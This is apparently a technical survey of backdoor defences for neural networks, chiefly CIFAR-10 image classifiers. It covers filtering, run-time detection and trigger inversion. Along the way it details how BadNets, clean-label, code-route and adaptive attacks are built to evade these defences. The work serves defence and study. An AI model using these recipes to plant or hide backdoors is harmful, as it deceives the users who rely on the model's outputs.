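# Defending neural networks against backdoors: detection, removal and certification

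## What a backdoor is and where a defender can act

A backdoor, or trojan, is behaviour hidden in a neural network that appears only when an input contains a trigger, which is a pattern or condition chosen by an attacker. On all other inputs the network works as its user expects. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, gave the problem its standard form. They trained a classifier of American traffic signs that mistook most stop signs for speed-limit signs when the stop signs had a small sticker on them. The network made the same mistake with a photograph of a real stop sign near their office after they stuck a yellow Post-it note on it.

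Training a neural network is expensive, so many users gather their data from the web, pay someone else to do the training, or download a finished network and adapt it. Each of these gives a stranger a chance to plant a backdoor, which an ordinary accuracy test will not expose. Defenders try to filter poisoned examples out of the data, scan finished models for backdoors, remove them, or prove that an attack below a certain size cannot change a prediction. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) analysed 183 papers on defences. Language models can also carry backdoors, but most of the research concerns image classifiers, so the definitions below do too.

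### The running example: BadNets on CIFAR-10

Gu and colleagues worked with handwritten digits and traffic signs. Many later studies repeat their attack, now called BadNets, on the CIFAR-10 set of small photographs. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes 60,000 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes such as bird, cat and truck, with 50,000 for training (exactly 5,000 per class) and 10,000 for testing.

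Suppose the attacker picks "bird" as the target class, the label that triggered inputs should receive. The trigger is a black-and-white square of 3 × 3 pixels in a corner of the image, the pattern that Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, describe for BadNets. The attacker takes 500 training images from the other nine classes, pastes the square onto each, changes their labels to "bird" and puts them back. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2022), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, write the pasting step with a trigger $v$ and a mask $m$, which equals 1 where the square goes and 0 everywhere else:

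$$\tilde{x}_{ij} = \begin{cases} v_{ij} & \text{if } m_{ij} = 1 \\ x_{ij} & \text{if } m_{ij} = 0 \end{cases}$$

The victim then trains the network in the usual way. Training adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to make the total loss, a measure of error on the training labels, as small as possible. With poisoned data in the set, that total has two parts:

$$\min_\theta \; \sum_{\text{clean}} L(f_\theta(x_i), y_i) \; + \sum_{\text{poisoned}} L(f_\theta(\tilde{x}_i), \text{bird})$$

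Trucks, cats and ships labeled "bird" have little in common except the square, so the easiest way to reduce the second sum is to associate the square with that label. This barely increases the first sum, because clean images almost never contain the square.

The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered. Here it is 500 out of 50,000, or 1%. The share is much higher within the target class, "bird", where 500 of the now 5,500 examples, about 9%, are poisoned. This higher share helps a defender who examines one class at a time. An attacker can succeed with far less than 1%. Turner and colleagues planted a working backdoor with about 75 images, 0.15% of the training set.

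Defenders often rely on a clean set, a collection of trusted examples whose size researchers usually give as a percentage of the training set. On CIFAR-10, a clean set of 1% is 500 images, or 50 per class, and one of 0.02% is 10 images, or one per class if the defender chooses them evenly. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of attacks and defences, allows methods that retrain the network on clean data to use 5% of the training set, or 2,500 CIFAR-10 images. A defender with only 10 images cannot measure accuracy properly, because each image changes the result by ten percentage points.

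### Why one number is not enough

Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model classifies correctly:

$$\mathrm{CA} = \Pr_{(x,y)}\left[f_\theta(x) = y\right]$$

For the attack success rate, let $T(x)$ be the input $x$ with the trigger added and $t$ the target class. The rate is the share of triggered inputs, from classes other than the target, that the model assigns to the target:

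$$\mathrm{ASR} = \Pr_{(x,y)}\left[f_\theta(T(x)) = t \;\middle|\; y \neq t\right]$$

The condition $y \neq t$ matters, and not every paper includes it. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula that runs over all test inputs. With that formula, a perfect network with no backdoor would score 10% on CIFAR-10, because a tenth of the test images really are birds.

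A model with a backdoor can have excellent clean accuracy. In *Prompting the Unseen* (2024), a ResNet-18 (a common image network) trained on unpoisoned CIFAR-10 data reaches a clean accuracy of 93.7%. The same network with a BadNets backdoor reaches 93.6%, with an attack success rate of 100%. In Gu and colleagues' account of the attack, the user accepts a model only if it passes an accuracy test on held-out data, so the attacker's first goal is to pass that test.

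The attack success rate is just as misleading on its own. A "repair" that makes the network classify every input as "truck" brings the attack success rate to zero, but it also lowers clean accuracy to 10%. Guo and colleagues therefore require removal to be harmless, meaning that it should leave clean accuracy roughly unchanged and push attack success close to zero.

Even both numbers together leave something out. After a repair, a ship with the trigger on it may no longer count as a bird and yet come out as a frog. Wu and colleagues therefore also report robust accuracy, the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to their true class. They also combine the two main measures into a defence effectiveness rate,

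$$\mathrm{DER} = \frac{\max(0, \Delta_{\mathrm{ASR}}) - \max(0, \Delta_{\mathrm{CA}}) + 1}{2}$$

where each $\Delta$ is the drop that the defence causes. A combined score like this needs care. Doing nothing at all earns 0.5. Replacing the backdoored ResNet-18 above with the constant answer "truck" earns 0.58, so a ruined model comes out ahead of an untouched one.

Researchers can compute the attack success rate because they planted the trigger themselves. A company with a suspicious model does not know $T$. It can measure clean accuracy if it has enough clean data, but it has to judge from indirect evidence whether a repair worked.

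### Labels and triggers

BadNets is a dirty-label attack: the poisoned images carry wrong labels. Anyone who sees a truck labelled "bird" may become suspicious. A clean-label attack alters the images but leaves their labels correct. It suits an attacker who can post images on the web for others to collect but can't control how they label them.

Clean-label attacks are harder to carry out. Turner and colleagues first tried the obvious version, which is to stamp the trigger on images that already belong to the target class, and it mostly failed. A network can recognise a bird from its ordinary features, so training has little reason to tie the label to the square. Their answer was to make the stamped birds difficult to recognise. One method uses a generative model to shift the picture part of the way towards another class. The other takes a separately trained classifier and looks for the small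 change to the image that raises its loss the most:

$$x_{\mathrm{adv}} = \underset{\|x' - x\|_p \le \varepsilon}{\arg\max} \; L(x', y, \theta)$$

The bound $\varepsilon$ keeps the change small enough that a person still sees a bird. The attacker then adds the square. During training, the usual features are no longer enough to classify these images, so the network learns to depend on the square. The attacker can later put the same square on a truck to have it classified as a bird. All the poisoned images are now in the target class, where 500 of them would make up 10% of the 5,000 birds.

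Triggers also vary. The square is a fixed trigger, identical on every image. Fixed triggers can also cover the whole picture. The Blended attack mixes a faint second image into the first, so that each pixel becomes $\lambda v_{ij} + (1-\lambda)x_{ij}$, while WaNet bends every image slightly in the same way. *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (Nguyen and Tran, 2020) instead trains a generator to make a different trigger for each input. It also makes the triggers non-reusable, so that one made for a particular image should fail on another. Such triggers are a problem for trigger inversion, in which a defender uses optimisation to search for an input pattern that sends many inputs to one class, because there may be no such pattern.

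### Three routes into the model

An attacker can insert a backdoor through a model's training data, its training code or its weights. The attacks described so far poison the training data, which requires only that the victim train on the poisoned data.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, demonstrated the code route. Their attacker changes the function that computes the loss, for example in an open-source library that the victim uses. While training runs, the altered code makes triggered copies of the inputs, computes a separate loss on them, and returns a mixture:

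$$\ell = \alpha_0 \ell_{\text{main}} + \alpha_1 \ell_{\text{backdoor}} + \alpha_2 \ell_{\text{evasion}}$$

The last term is optional and trains the model to evade a particular defence. The attacker never sees the data or the finished model and so cannot tune the coefficients $\alpha$ by hand. Instead, the code sets them during training with an optimisation method for conflicting objectives. The stored dataset stays clean, so inspecting it will not reveal the backdoor.

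Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also extended the notion of a trigger to include semantic triggers, which occur in ordinary inputs. With these, the attacker does not have to modify anything once the model is in use. In one of their attacks, a model that rates reviews treats every review containing a certain name as positive.

On the third route, the victim receives tampered weights. The contractor who trained the model may have tampered with them, or someone may have edited a saved copy in a public repository. Abbasi and colleagues also describe attacks that flip individual bits of the weights in a device's memory. A dishonest contractor may well have used poisoned data, but that makes little difference to the customer, who never sees the data. Adapting the model to a new task does not reliably remove the backdoor. Gu and colleagues retrained the final layers of their traffic-sign network on clean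 Swedish signs, and the trigger still lowered its accuracy.

All three routes change the model itself, whereas an adversarial example changes only the input. The change is small and computed to make an honestly trained network err. Gu and colleagues compare this to a bug in a program that nobody sabotaged. A backdoor attacker has to interfere earlier but can choose any trigger, such as an everyday sticker. Defenders can find the two hard to tell apart, because some adversarial changes are universal, which means that one pattern fools a network on many different images. Finding a pattern that pushes most images into one class therefore does not by itself prove that somebody planted it.

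Backdoors also differ from older kinds of data poisoning. Turner and colleagues describe attacks that aim to lower a model's accuracy, which a user can notice on held-out data. Other attacks make the model misclassify a few specific test inputs without a trigger. A backdoor does not lower accuracy on held-out data, and it can be used on any input to which the attacker can add the trigger.

### Where the defender stands

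A defender's options depend first on what they can access. Someone with the training data can search it for poisoned examples before training starts. Someone who also controls training can change the procedure, for instance by tracking the loss on each example and holding back the suspicious ones. A person who downloads a model usually has only the weights, but can look at the activity of individual neurons and prune or retrain them. A customer who queries a model on someone else's server is in the weakest position, because they see only the answers. *Prompting the Unseen* proposes a way to detect backdoors with only this access.

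Where a defender acts determines which of the attacker's routes the defence can cover. Filtering the dataset does not stop backdoors introduced through malicious code or edited weights. A defender can inspect the finished model whichever route the attacker took, but by then any backdoor is already in place.

Abad and colleagues call it a standard assumption that the defender also has some clean data, meaning trusted examples that were not used in training. The defender uses them to measure clean accuracy and as a reference for what is normal. Most removal methods in the benchmark by Wu and colleagues need clean examples, and a defender who has too few may be unable to use them. One exception is CLP, a pruning method that works from the weights alone.

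| Family of defences | What the defender needs | What the defender gets |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | The training set; often a clean set or control of training | Filtered data, from which to train a new model |
| Scanning a model | The weights, or only queries for some methods; usually clean examples | A verdict on the model, sometimes with a reconstructed trigger |
| Removal | The weights and the ability to change them; usually a clean set | A repaired model |
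| Run-time detection | The model in operation and each incoming input; often clean examples | A rejected input |
| Certification | Control over training or over how the model makes predictions; a stated limit on the attack | A certificate for a prediction |

Defenders can use these families of methods in sequence, but they do not have to. If a scan finds a backdoor, the defender can then discard or repair the model. Guo and colleagues point out that a defender can also skip the scan and treat every suspect model as if it had a backdoor, at the risk of damaging a clean one. Run-time detection leaves the backdoor in the model, so it has to catch the trigger each time it appears. A certificate applies to individual predictions, so the defender does not need to decide whether the model has a backdoor. It guarantees that an attack within the stated limit could not have changed those predictions,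 but it does not cover larger attacks.

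## Filtering poisoned examples in training and at run time

A patient person could find most of the 500 mislabelled images in the running example by looking through the 5,500 marked "bird". Clean-label attacks, which change the picture but keep the label, are much harder to spot. *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) measured how precisely people pick out clean images by eye, and found that they did little better than random selection against these attacks.

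Automatic filters rely on the traces that poisoned examples leave in a network. The defender trains a network on the suspect data, accepting that it may have a backdoor, and uses it to check the data for poisoned examples.

### Two groups inside one class

Before its last layer produces class scores, a network turns each image into a list of numbers, the image's features. A clean bird and a stamped truck both come out as "bird", but for different reasons, and Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, expected the difference to show in the features. Their method needs no trusted data:

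1. Train a network on the untrusted data.
2. Run every training image through it and record the activations of the last hidden layer.
3. Sort the images by label, and compress each image's activations to ten numbers with independent component analysis, a standard way of reducing dimensions.
4. Divide each class into two clusters with k-means, which places two centres and assigns every point to the nearer one.

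Guo and colleagues point out that k-means returns two clusters whether or not the class contains poison. The defender still has to decide whether one of them is suspicious.

The cheapest clue is size. Poison that makes up 9% of a class should land in a cluster of about 9%, whereas the clean classes in Chen and colleagues' experiments split somewhere between 50/50 and 70/30. Another clue is the silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters fit the data. If $a_i$ is the average distance from point $i$ to the rest of its own cluster and $b_i$ the average distance to the other cluster, then

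$$s_i = \frac{b_i - a_i}{\max(a_i, b_i)}$$

and the score is the average over all points. A value near zero suggests that k-means has cut a single cloud in half. Chen and colleagues suggest a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15, though their own results show how thin the margin is: a class of warning signs scored 0.09 with poison and 0.09 without.

The recommended test requires a second training run, in which the defender trains a new network without the suspicious cluster. The new network then classifies the images in that cluster. Let $l$ be the number of images assigned their stored label and $p$ the number assigned the most common other label. If $l/p$ is below 1, the cluster counts as poison. Suppose the cluster holds the 500 stamped images from the running example. The new network was not trained on images that link the square to "bird", so it might classify 5 of them as birds and the other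 495 correctly, with 55 in each of nine classes. The ratio is then 5/55, or 0.09. In the experiments, it was always above 3 for clean classes.

On handwritten digits with 10% poison, the clustering separated poisoned from clean images with 99.97% accuracy. Clustering the raw pixels in the same way gave 58.6%, so the method depends on the learned features. It also found all the poison in a set of traffic signs and in a set of film reviews where the trigger was a signature at the end of the text. The defender can then delete the poisoned examples and retrain from scratch, or restore the correct labels and continue training. On the digits, continuing took 14 passes through the relabelled images, while retraining took 80 passes through the full data. These were heavy attacks, however, with poison making up roughly a tenth or more of the target class.

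Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look at the same kind of features but search for a direction instead of clusters. For one class with $n$ examples, let $R(x_i)$ be the features of example $i$ and $\hat{R}$ their mean. The defender subtracts the mean from every feature vector, stacks the results as the rows of a matrix, and computes its top right singular vector $v$. This is the unit direction along which the centred features vary most. Each example then receives the outlier score

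$$\tau_i = \big( (R(x_i) - \hat{R}) \cdot v \big)^2$$

The score squares the projection because a singular vector has no fixed sign, so poisoned examples may have either large positive or large negative projections. If a clean bird image projects to 1 and a stamped truck image to −6, their scores are 1 and 36.

The defender sets an upper bound $\varepsilon$ on the number of poisoned examples, discards the $1.5\varepsilon$ highest-scoring examples in every class, and retrains from scratch. With $\varepsilon = 500$ on CIFAR-10, the defender discards 750 images from each of the ten classes, or 7,500 in all. At least 7,000 of these are clean.

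The covariance of the mixed class explains why the poison should line up with $v$. Suppose a share $q$ of the class is poison, and let $\Delta$ be the difference between the clean mean and the poisoned mean. Then

$$\Sigma = (1-q)\,\Sigma_{\text{clean}} + q\,\Sigma_{\text{poison}} + q(1-q)\,\Delta\Delta^\top$$

The last term stretches the cloud of features along the line that joins the two means. If the stretch is large enough, it dominates the top direction, and the poison ends up far out along it. Tran and colleagues prove that this works when

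$$\|\Delta\|^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{q}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is a bound on the variance of either group in any direction. With 500 stamped images among 5,500, the two means must be about 8 standard deviations apart. With only 50 among 5,050, the figure rises to about 25. The constants are loose, and the condition is sufficient, not necessary, but the tendency is real: the rarer the poison, the further it has to stand out.

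In one of the CIFAR-10 experiments, the trigger was a single grey pixel added to images of planes labelled as birds. With 500 such images, the attack success rate was 89.8%. The filter removed all but 7 of them, and retraining reduced the rate to 1.5%, close to the 1.2% of a network trained without poisoned images. A backdoor that the network has learned only weakly leaves a weaker trace for the filter to detect. With 250 images, the success rate was 74.2% and the filter missed 57 of them, although retraining still cut the rate to 2.0%. With a different pair of classes, 250 images gave a success rate of 99.8% and the filter caught every one.

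The technique is old for the field, but researchers still build on it. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies it to models of program code. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) uses the unsquared projection onto the top singular vector in federated learning, where many participants train a shared model on their own data.

### When poison and clean data mix

Activation clustering and spectral signatures both assume that poisoned and clean examples of the target class form separate groups in the feature space of a network trained on the poisoned set. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) call this assumption latent separability in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*. They first checked that it holds for six published attacks, then designed two attacks to break it.

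The attacker changes only training data, as in BadNets. After stamping the trigger on a set of images, however, the attacker relabels only some of them to the target class and leaves the correct labels on the rest. The training data then contains stamped trucks, some labelled "bird" and others labelled "truck", so the network can no longer fit the data with the rule "square means bird". It has to combine the trigger with the ordinary content of the picture, and the features of the poisoned images move closer to those of clean ones.

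On its own this would also weaken the backdoor, so Qi and colleagues use faint, partial triggers in the training data and the full trigger in the attack. In Adaptive-Blend, the trigger is an overlay cut into 16 pieces. Each poisoned image gets a random half of the pieces at 15% opacity, and at test time the attacker applies the whole overlay at 20%. In Adaptive-Patch, each poisoned image gets one of four semi-transparent patches, and the attacker later applies two of them at full strength. Because the training triggers vary from image to image, the poisoned examples also scatter instead of clustering together.

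The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 with 150 relabelled images, 0.3% of the training set. Each cell under a defence gives the share of poisoned images found, then the attack success rate after retraining, both in per cent. SPECTRE is a later method, related to spectral signatures, that relies more heavily on robust statistics.

| Attack | Success rate, no defence | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE |
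|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.9 | 100.0 / 1.1 | 98.0 / 1.3 | 100.0 / 0.8 |
| Blended | 89.0 | 0.0 / 87.8 | 53.8 / 58.6 | 96.4 / 5.7 |
| Clean-label | 93.6 | 33.3 / 62.2 | 94.4 / 40.8 | 100.0 / 1.6 |
| Input-aware | 97.5 | 30.6 / 69.7 | 87.8 / 72.4 | 99.8 / 7.7 |
| Adaptive-Blend | 76.5 | 0.0 / 76.0 | 13.3 / 62.0 | 6.9 / 69.0 |
| Adaptive-Patch | 97.5 | 0.0 / 97.5 | 10.0 / 93.1 | 0.0 / 94.8 |

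SPECTRE works against every older attack but fails against both new ones. The clean-label row also suggests that removing nearly all the poison may not be enough. Spectral signatures found 94.4% of it on average, leaving about 8 of 150 images, but the attack still had a 40.8% success rate on the retrained networks.

The adaptive attacks also have limits. Adaptive-Blend gives up some success for stealth. When Qi and colleagues raised the number of relabelled images to 1,000, the filters began to catch the poison again because the trigger had become too common to hide. Adding correctly labelled images is not enough on its own, since the success rate of Adaptive-Blend fell to 52.1% without the weakened triggers. Poisoned and clean features also remain somewhat different. A classifier given labels for which images are poisoned can still partly separate them from clean ones, so a better filter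 may be possible. However, the defender does not have those labels, and a proof covered in the section on theory shows that poison cannot be identified without any assumptions.

Clean-label poison causes a further problem for activation clustering. The method's best test trains a new network without the suspect cluster and relies on that network assigning poisoned images to their true class instead of their labelled one. A stamped bird is already labelled as a bird, so the new network may well classify it as one, and the test would then clear the cluster.

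Very low poisoning rates make detection harder, as the separation condition suggests, but they do not guarantee that an attack goes undetected. Qi and colleagues cut the ordinary Blended attack to 50 images, 0.1% of the training set. SPECTRE still found 84% of them, and the attack's success rate fell from 69.7% to 8.7% after retraining. SPECTRE failed against attacks that combined a low rate with poison designed to blend in with clean data.

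Filters can also remove clean data. In Qi and colleagues' test on an unpoisoned CIFAR-10 set, spectral signatures discarded 15% of the images, and clean accuracy fell from 92.0% to 90.9%. Activation clustering discarded nothing in that test, but *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports a case where it performed poorly, using triggers that work on normally trained networks. The silhouette scores of clean image sets overlapped with those of sets that also contained triggered images, and many clean sets scored among the highest. These triggers were not planted by poisoning the training data, so the result is more relevant to using the score to detect an attack in progress than to filtering a training set.

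### Training around the poison

Some defences track how fast a network learns each example. A network usually learns the trigger square sooner than the varied appearance of real birds, so the loss on poisoned examples tends to drop early.

Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL), which Li, Lyu and colleagues published in 2021, uses this in three stages. The defender first trains on the whole dataset with a modified loss,

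$$L_{\text{LGA}} = \operatorname{sign}(L - \gamma) \cdot L$$

where $L$ is the usual loss on an example and $\gamma$ a small threshold. While $L$ is above $\gamma$, training lowers it as usual. Once it falls below, the sign flips and training pushes it back up. With $\gamma = 0.5$, an example with a loss of 0.8 contributes 0.8, and one with a loss of 0.3 contributes −0.3, which training can reduce only by raising the loss again. Ordinary examples end up hovering around the threshold. Poisoned examples reinforce one another so strongly that their loss tends to sink below it anyway.

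After 20 passes through the data, the defender sets aside the 1% of examples with the lowest loss, which is 500 images on CIFAR-10, and continues training on the rest. Finally, the defender makes the network unlearn the isolated examples by training for a few passes to raise the loss on them. The isolated set does not have to contain all the poison. If 5,000 images carry the trigger, unlearning 500 of them is enough to stop the network from associating the trigger with the label "bird".

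Zhao and Wressnegger (2025), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, note that too small a threshold $\gamma$ leaves the backdoor in place, too large a threshold reduces clean accuracy, and the right value depends on the attack. Their comparison used the best of six values for ABL, which a real defender could not have identified without knowing the trigger.

Another approach is to find the clean examples and train mainly on those. DBD, a method from 2022, first trains a network for 1,000 passes without labels, so that it learns what the images look like before wrong labels can affect it. DBD then trains the network briefly with labels and treats the half of the dataset with the lower loss as clean. This selection can fail. In one of Zhao and Wressnegger's tests, the Blended attack poisoned 10% of the training set, but 11.6% of the half that DBD selected as clean was poisoned.

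Zhao and Wressnegger's own method, HARVEY, turns the idea around. Learning to classify clean images is hard and learning a backdoor is easy, so they train a reference model that is as specialised in the poison as possible and use it to recognise poisoned examples. They measure each example with a loss that depends only on $p(y|x)$, the probability the model assigns to the example's stored label $y$:

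$$L_{\text{RCE}} = C \cdot (1 - p(y|x))$$

Here $C$ is a constant. HARVEY splits the data at $C/2$, which amounts to asking whether the reference model gives the stored label a probability above one half. The procedure has four stages:

1. **Initial guess.** Train a network normally for 20 passes and mark the half of the data with the lowest loss as suspicious. Most of it is clean, but nearly all the poison should be in there.
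2. **Learning the backdoor.** Start a new reference model. In each of 20 rounds, train it on the suspicious examples, then unlearn the presumed clean ones for a single pass. Split the entire dataset again at $C/2$, and take the lower-loss half of the suspicious part into the next round. The model becomes steadily better at the backdoor and worse at everything else.
3. **Rescuing clean examples.** By the last round the reference model is so biased towards the target class that real birds also have a low loss. The reference model from the first round still knows something about ordinary images, so the defender uses it to pick the real birds back out.
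4. **Final training.** Discard what is left of the suspicious part and train a new network on the rest in the usual way.

The next table compares this with ABL and DBD for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The poisoning rate is 10%, except in the clean-label attack, which poisons half of the target class. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then attack success rate, in per cent.

| Attack | No defence | ABL | DBD | HARVEY |
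|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 93.8 / 100.0 | 90.7 / 0.4 | 93.2 / 14.7 | 93.3 / 0.6 |
| Blended | 94.0 / 100.0 | 87.7 / 6.6 | 90.3 / 99.9 | 93.4 / 0.6 |
| Clean-label | 94.3 / 100.0 | 79.4 / 0.8 | 93.0 / 100.0 | 93.5 / 0.5 |
| Input-aware | 93.6 / 100.0 | 93.3 / 6.3 | 87.9 / 83.2 | 93.1 / 0.8 |
| WaNet | 93.4 / 99.9 | 88.7 / 55.8 | 93.0 / 15.3 | 93.6 / 1.2 |

On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder set of 100,000 images in 200 classes, HARVEY kept the success rate below 0.5% for every attack, while ABL left the Blended attack's success rate at almost 100%. HARVEY is also reasonably fast. On CIFAR-10 it took 0.95 hours, compared with 0.52 for ordinary training and more than 19 for DBD.

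HARVEY discards many clean images along with the poisoned ones. Against BadNets, it removed all 5,000 poisoned images but also about 4,000 clean ones, so only 56% of what it discarded was poison. This barely matters on CIFAR-10, where the remaining 41,000 images are enough to train a good classifier. It could matter more when data is scarce or some classes are rare. When the data contained no poison, HARVEY lowered the ResNet-18's accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

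Zhao and Wressnegger also tried an attack designed against HARVEY. The attacker adds many copies of one clean image, which the network learns as easily as the poison, to try to make HARVEY target the copies instead. The attack's success rate never exceeded 2.6%, though clean accuracy fell as low as 88.1%.

It is unclear whether HARVEY would withstand the attacks of Qi and colleagues. Its first stage depends on the network learning the trigger as a quick shortcut, which the correctly labelled stamped images in Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch are meant to prevent. Neither attack is among the six in the main comparison. Most of those tests also used 5,000 poisoned images, while Qi and colleagues used 150 relabelled images in their experiments. Zhao and Wressnegger report that HARVEY also works at poisoning rates below 10%, but against the ordinary attacks.

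### Sifting out a small clean set

A defender may not need to find every poisoned example, because many methods for scanning or repairing a model require only a small clean set, often less than 1% of the training data. Without a trusted source, the defender has to pick those examples from the suspect data, and mistakenly including a few poisoned ones can ruin the repair.

Zeng and colleagues measured how few poisoned images it takes to undermine defenses that rely on clean data. They planted a BadNets backdoor with a 97.4% success rate in a classifier of German traffic signs, then gave two removal methods 1,000 clean images each. Neural Cleanse lowered the success rate to 18.8%, and I-BAU lowered it to 12.6%. When the clean set contained 30 poisoned images, Neural Cleanse lowered the rate only to 62.7%. With just 8, I-BAU lowered it only to 81.8%. Both methods stamp a trigger on some clean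 images and retrain the network to give the correct label anyway, but the hidden poisoned images train it to give the attacker's label. A single poisoned image among 100 hurt a detector of poisoned images even more, cutting the share it caught from 99.95% to 3.1%.

A filter for this purpose therefore needs high precision, meaning that almost everything it selects must be clean, but it can reject most of the good data. Zeng and colleagues tried keeping the examples in each class with the lowest scores on existing outlier measures, including the spectral score, but many of these selections were worse than random.

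Their own method, Meta-Sift, starts from the observation that poisoned data follow a different pattern from clean data. A network trained only on clean images will call a stamped truck a truck, so its loss on the label "bird" is high. Meta-Sift looks for the subset $S$ of the dataset $D$ for which this mismatch is greatest:

$$\max_{S \subset D} \; L\big(D \setminus S;\, \theta^*(S)\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^*(S) = \arg\min_\theta L(S; \theta)$$

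The inner problem is to train a network on a subset $S$, and the outer problem is to choose $S$ so that this network does as badly as possible on everything left out. Trying every subset is infeasible, so Meta-Sift gives each example a continuous weight that reflects how likely it is to belong in $S$, and adjusts the weights by gradient steps while the network trains. It repeats the process on randomly perturbed copies of the data and combines the weights before selecting the final examples.

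Zeng and colleagues tested Meta-Sift on four datasets under twelve attack settings and report 100% precision under a wide range of attacks. Existing defences worked about as well with the sifted images as with randomly chosen clean data, and sometimes better. The result depends on poison shifting the data noticeably, which an adaptive attacker would try to avoid.

The size of the set also matters. Suppose a defender draws images at random from the poisoned CIFAR-10 set in the running example, taking the same number from each class. Only the "bird" class contains poison, at 9%. With 50 images per class, the defender should expect four or five poisoned images and has about a 1% chance of getting none. With one image per class, there is a 91% chance that all ten are clean, even without any sifting. A removal method that works with ten images would therefore make it much easier to get a clean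 set, although about one time in eleven, one of the ten images would be poisoned.

### Checking inputs at run time

A defender without the training data can still check inputs at run time and reject any that seem to contain a trigger.

STRIP, which Gao, Xu and colleagues introduced in 2019, relies on the strength of the trigger. The defender blends the incoming image with a number of clean images, one at a time, and records the class probabilities for each blend. A ship mixed with a frog should confuse the network. A ship with the square on it, mixed with the same frog, still has the square, and the network still answers "bird". STRIP measures the confusion as entropy, averaged over $N$ blends:

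$$H = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \sum_{c} p_{n,c} \log_2 p_{n,c}$$

Here $p_{n,c}$ is the probability of class $c$ for blend $n$. Suppose a blend with the clean ship gives 0.5 for "ship", 0.3 for "frog" and 0.2 for "truck", so its entropy is 1.49 bits. If a blend with the triggered ship gives 0.98 for "bird" and 0.01 for each of two other classes, its entropy is 0.16 bits. The defender measures $H$ on clean inputs beforehand and sets the threshold so that only a small share, say 1%, fall below it.

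SCALE-UP, from Junfeng Guo, Yiming Li and colleagues (2023), needs only the predicted labels, so query access is enough. The defender multiplies all pixel values by several factors in turn, caps them at the maximum, and scores the image by the fraction of factors that leave the prediction unchanged. With pixel values between 0 and 1 and a factor of 3, a pixel of 0.3 becomes 0.9, while one of 0.5 would become 1.5 and is capped at 1. An ordinary photograph soon washes out, but the black-and-white square does not change, since 0 stays 0 and 1 stays 1. If the defender tries five factors, a clean truck might keep its label for two of them, a score of 0.4, while a truck with the square is classified as "bird" all five times, a score of 1. A threshold of 0.8 would separate them.

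The same arithmetic explains how SCALE-UP can fail. Handwritten digits consist almost entirely of black and white pixels, so amplification barely alters them, and a clean digit will usually keep its label too. A faint overlay does change as the picture saturates, so a poisoned image may lose its label. STRIP has a comparable weakness with input-aware triggers, each of which works only on its own image, because blending alters that image. The attacks of Qi and colleagues may make both methods less effective because they stop the network from relying on the trigger alone.

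In their survey, Abbasi and colleagues describe newer detectors that work along similar lines. TeCo, for example, corrupts an input in several ways and checks whether the predictions stay consistent. Other work offers a statistical guarantee on the false-alarm rate. Overall, they consider run-time detectors attractive in practice, but say that these detectors take time and produce false positives, and that attackers can evade them with input-aware triggers or triggers that survive image transformations.

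False alarms matter more at run time than in training, because each one denies service to a legitimate user. Suppose a service handles a million images a day, ten of them carry a trigger, and the threshold rejects 1% of clean inputs. The service then rejects about 10,000 legitimate requests a day to stop at most ten attacks. Setting the threshold to reject fewer clean inputs also lets more triggers through.

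## Scanning a trained model for a backdoor

Someone who downloads a trained model rarely gets its training data, so they usually can't filter out poisoned examples and have to examine the model itself, with whatever clean examples they can find. They can use trigger inversion, which tries to reconstruct the trigger, or weight analysis, which looks for statistical traces of tampering in the parameters, usually without running the model. The largest test of both methods was TrojAI, a programme that the American intelligence research agency IARPA started in 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports its final results.

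### Searching for a trigger with Neural Cleanse

Neural Cleanse (2019) is the best-known form of trigger inversion, and researchers still test new attacks against it. It relies on a backdoor trigger being much smaller than the pattern needed to change a clean network's classifications. To make a clean network classify trucks, cats and ships as "frog", a pattern has to cover much of each picture. If the network has the BadNets backdoor from the running example, nine pixels are enough to make it classify them all as "bird". *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) describes this as a "shortcut" into the target class. The defender does not know which class is the target, so they search for the smallest shortcut into every class and compare their sizes.

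For a candidate class $t$, the defender takes $N$ clean images $x_i$ and optimises a pattern $v$ and a mask $m$ together:

$$\min_{m,\,v} \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(f_\theta((1-m)\odot x_i + m\odot v),\; t\big) \; + \; \lambda \|m\|_1$$

The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The attacker's mask contained only zeros and ones, but the entries of this one can take any value from zero to one, so gradient steps can adjust them. A value of 0.5 mixes the pixel and the pattern equally. The first term is small when the network assigns the stamped images to $t$. The second term is the sum of the mask values, so it penalises large patterns.

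The coefficient $\lambda$ balances the two. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), a paper on backdoors that fine-tuning activates, uses 0.02, so a mask whose values sum to 100 adds 2.0 to the loss and one whose values sum to 20 adds 0.4. Its implementation runs for up to 300 steps per class and stops early once the average confidence in $t$ reaches 99%. It also adds a small penalty for differences between neighbouring mask values, which discourages scattered dots.

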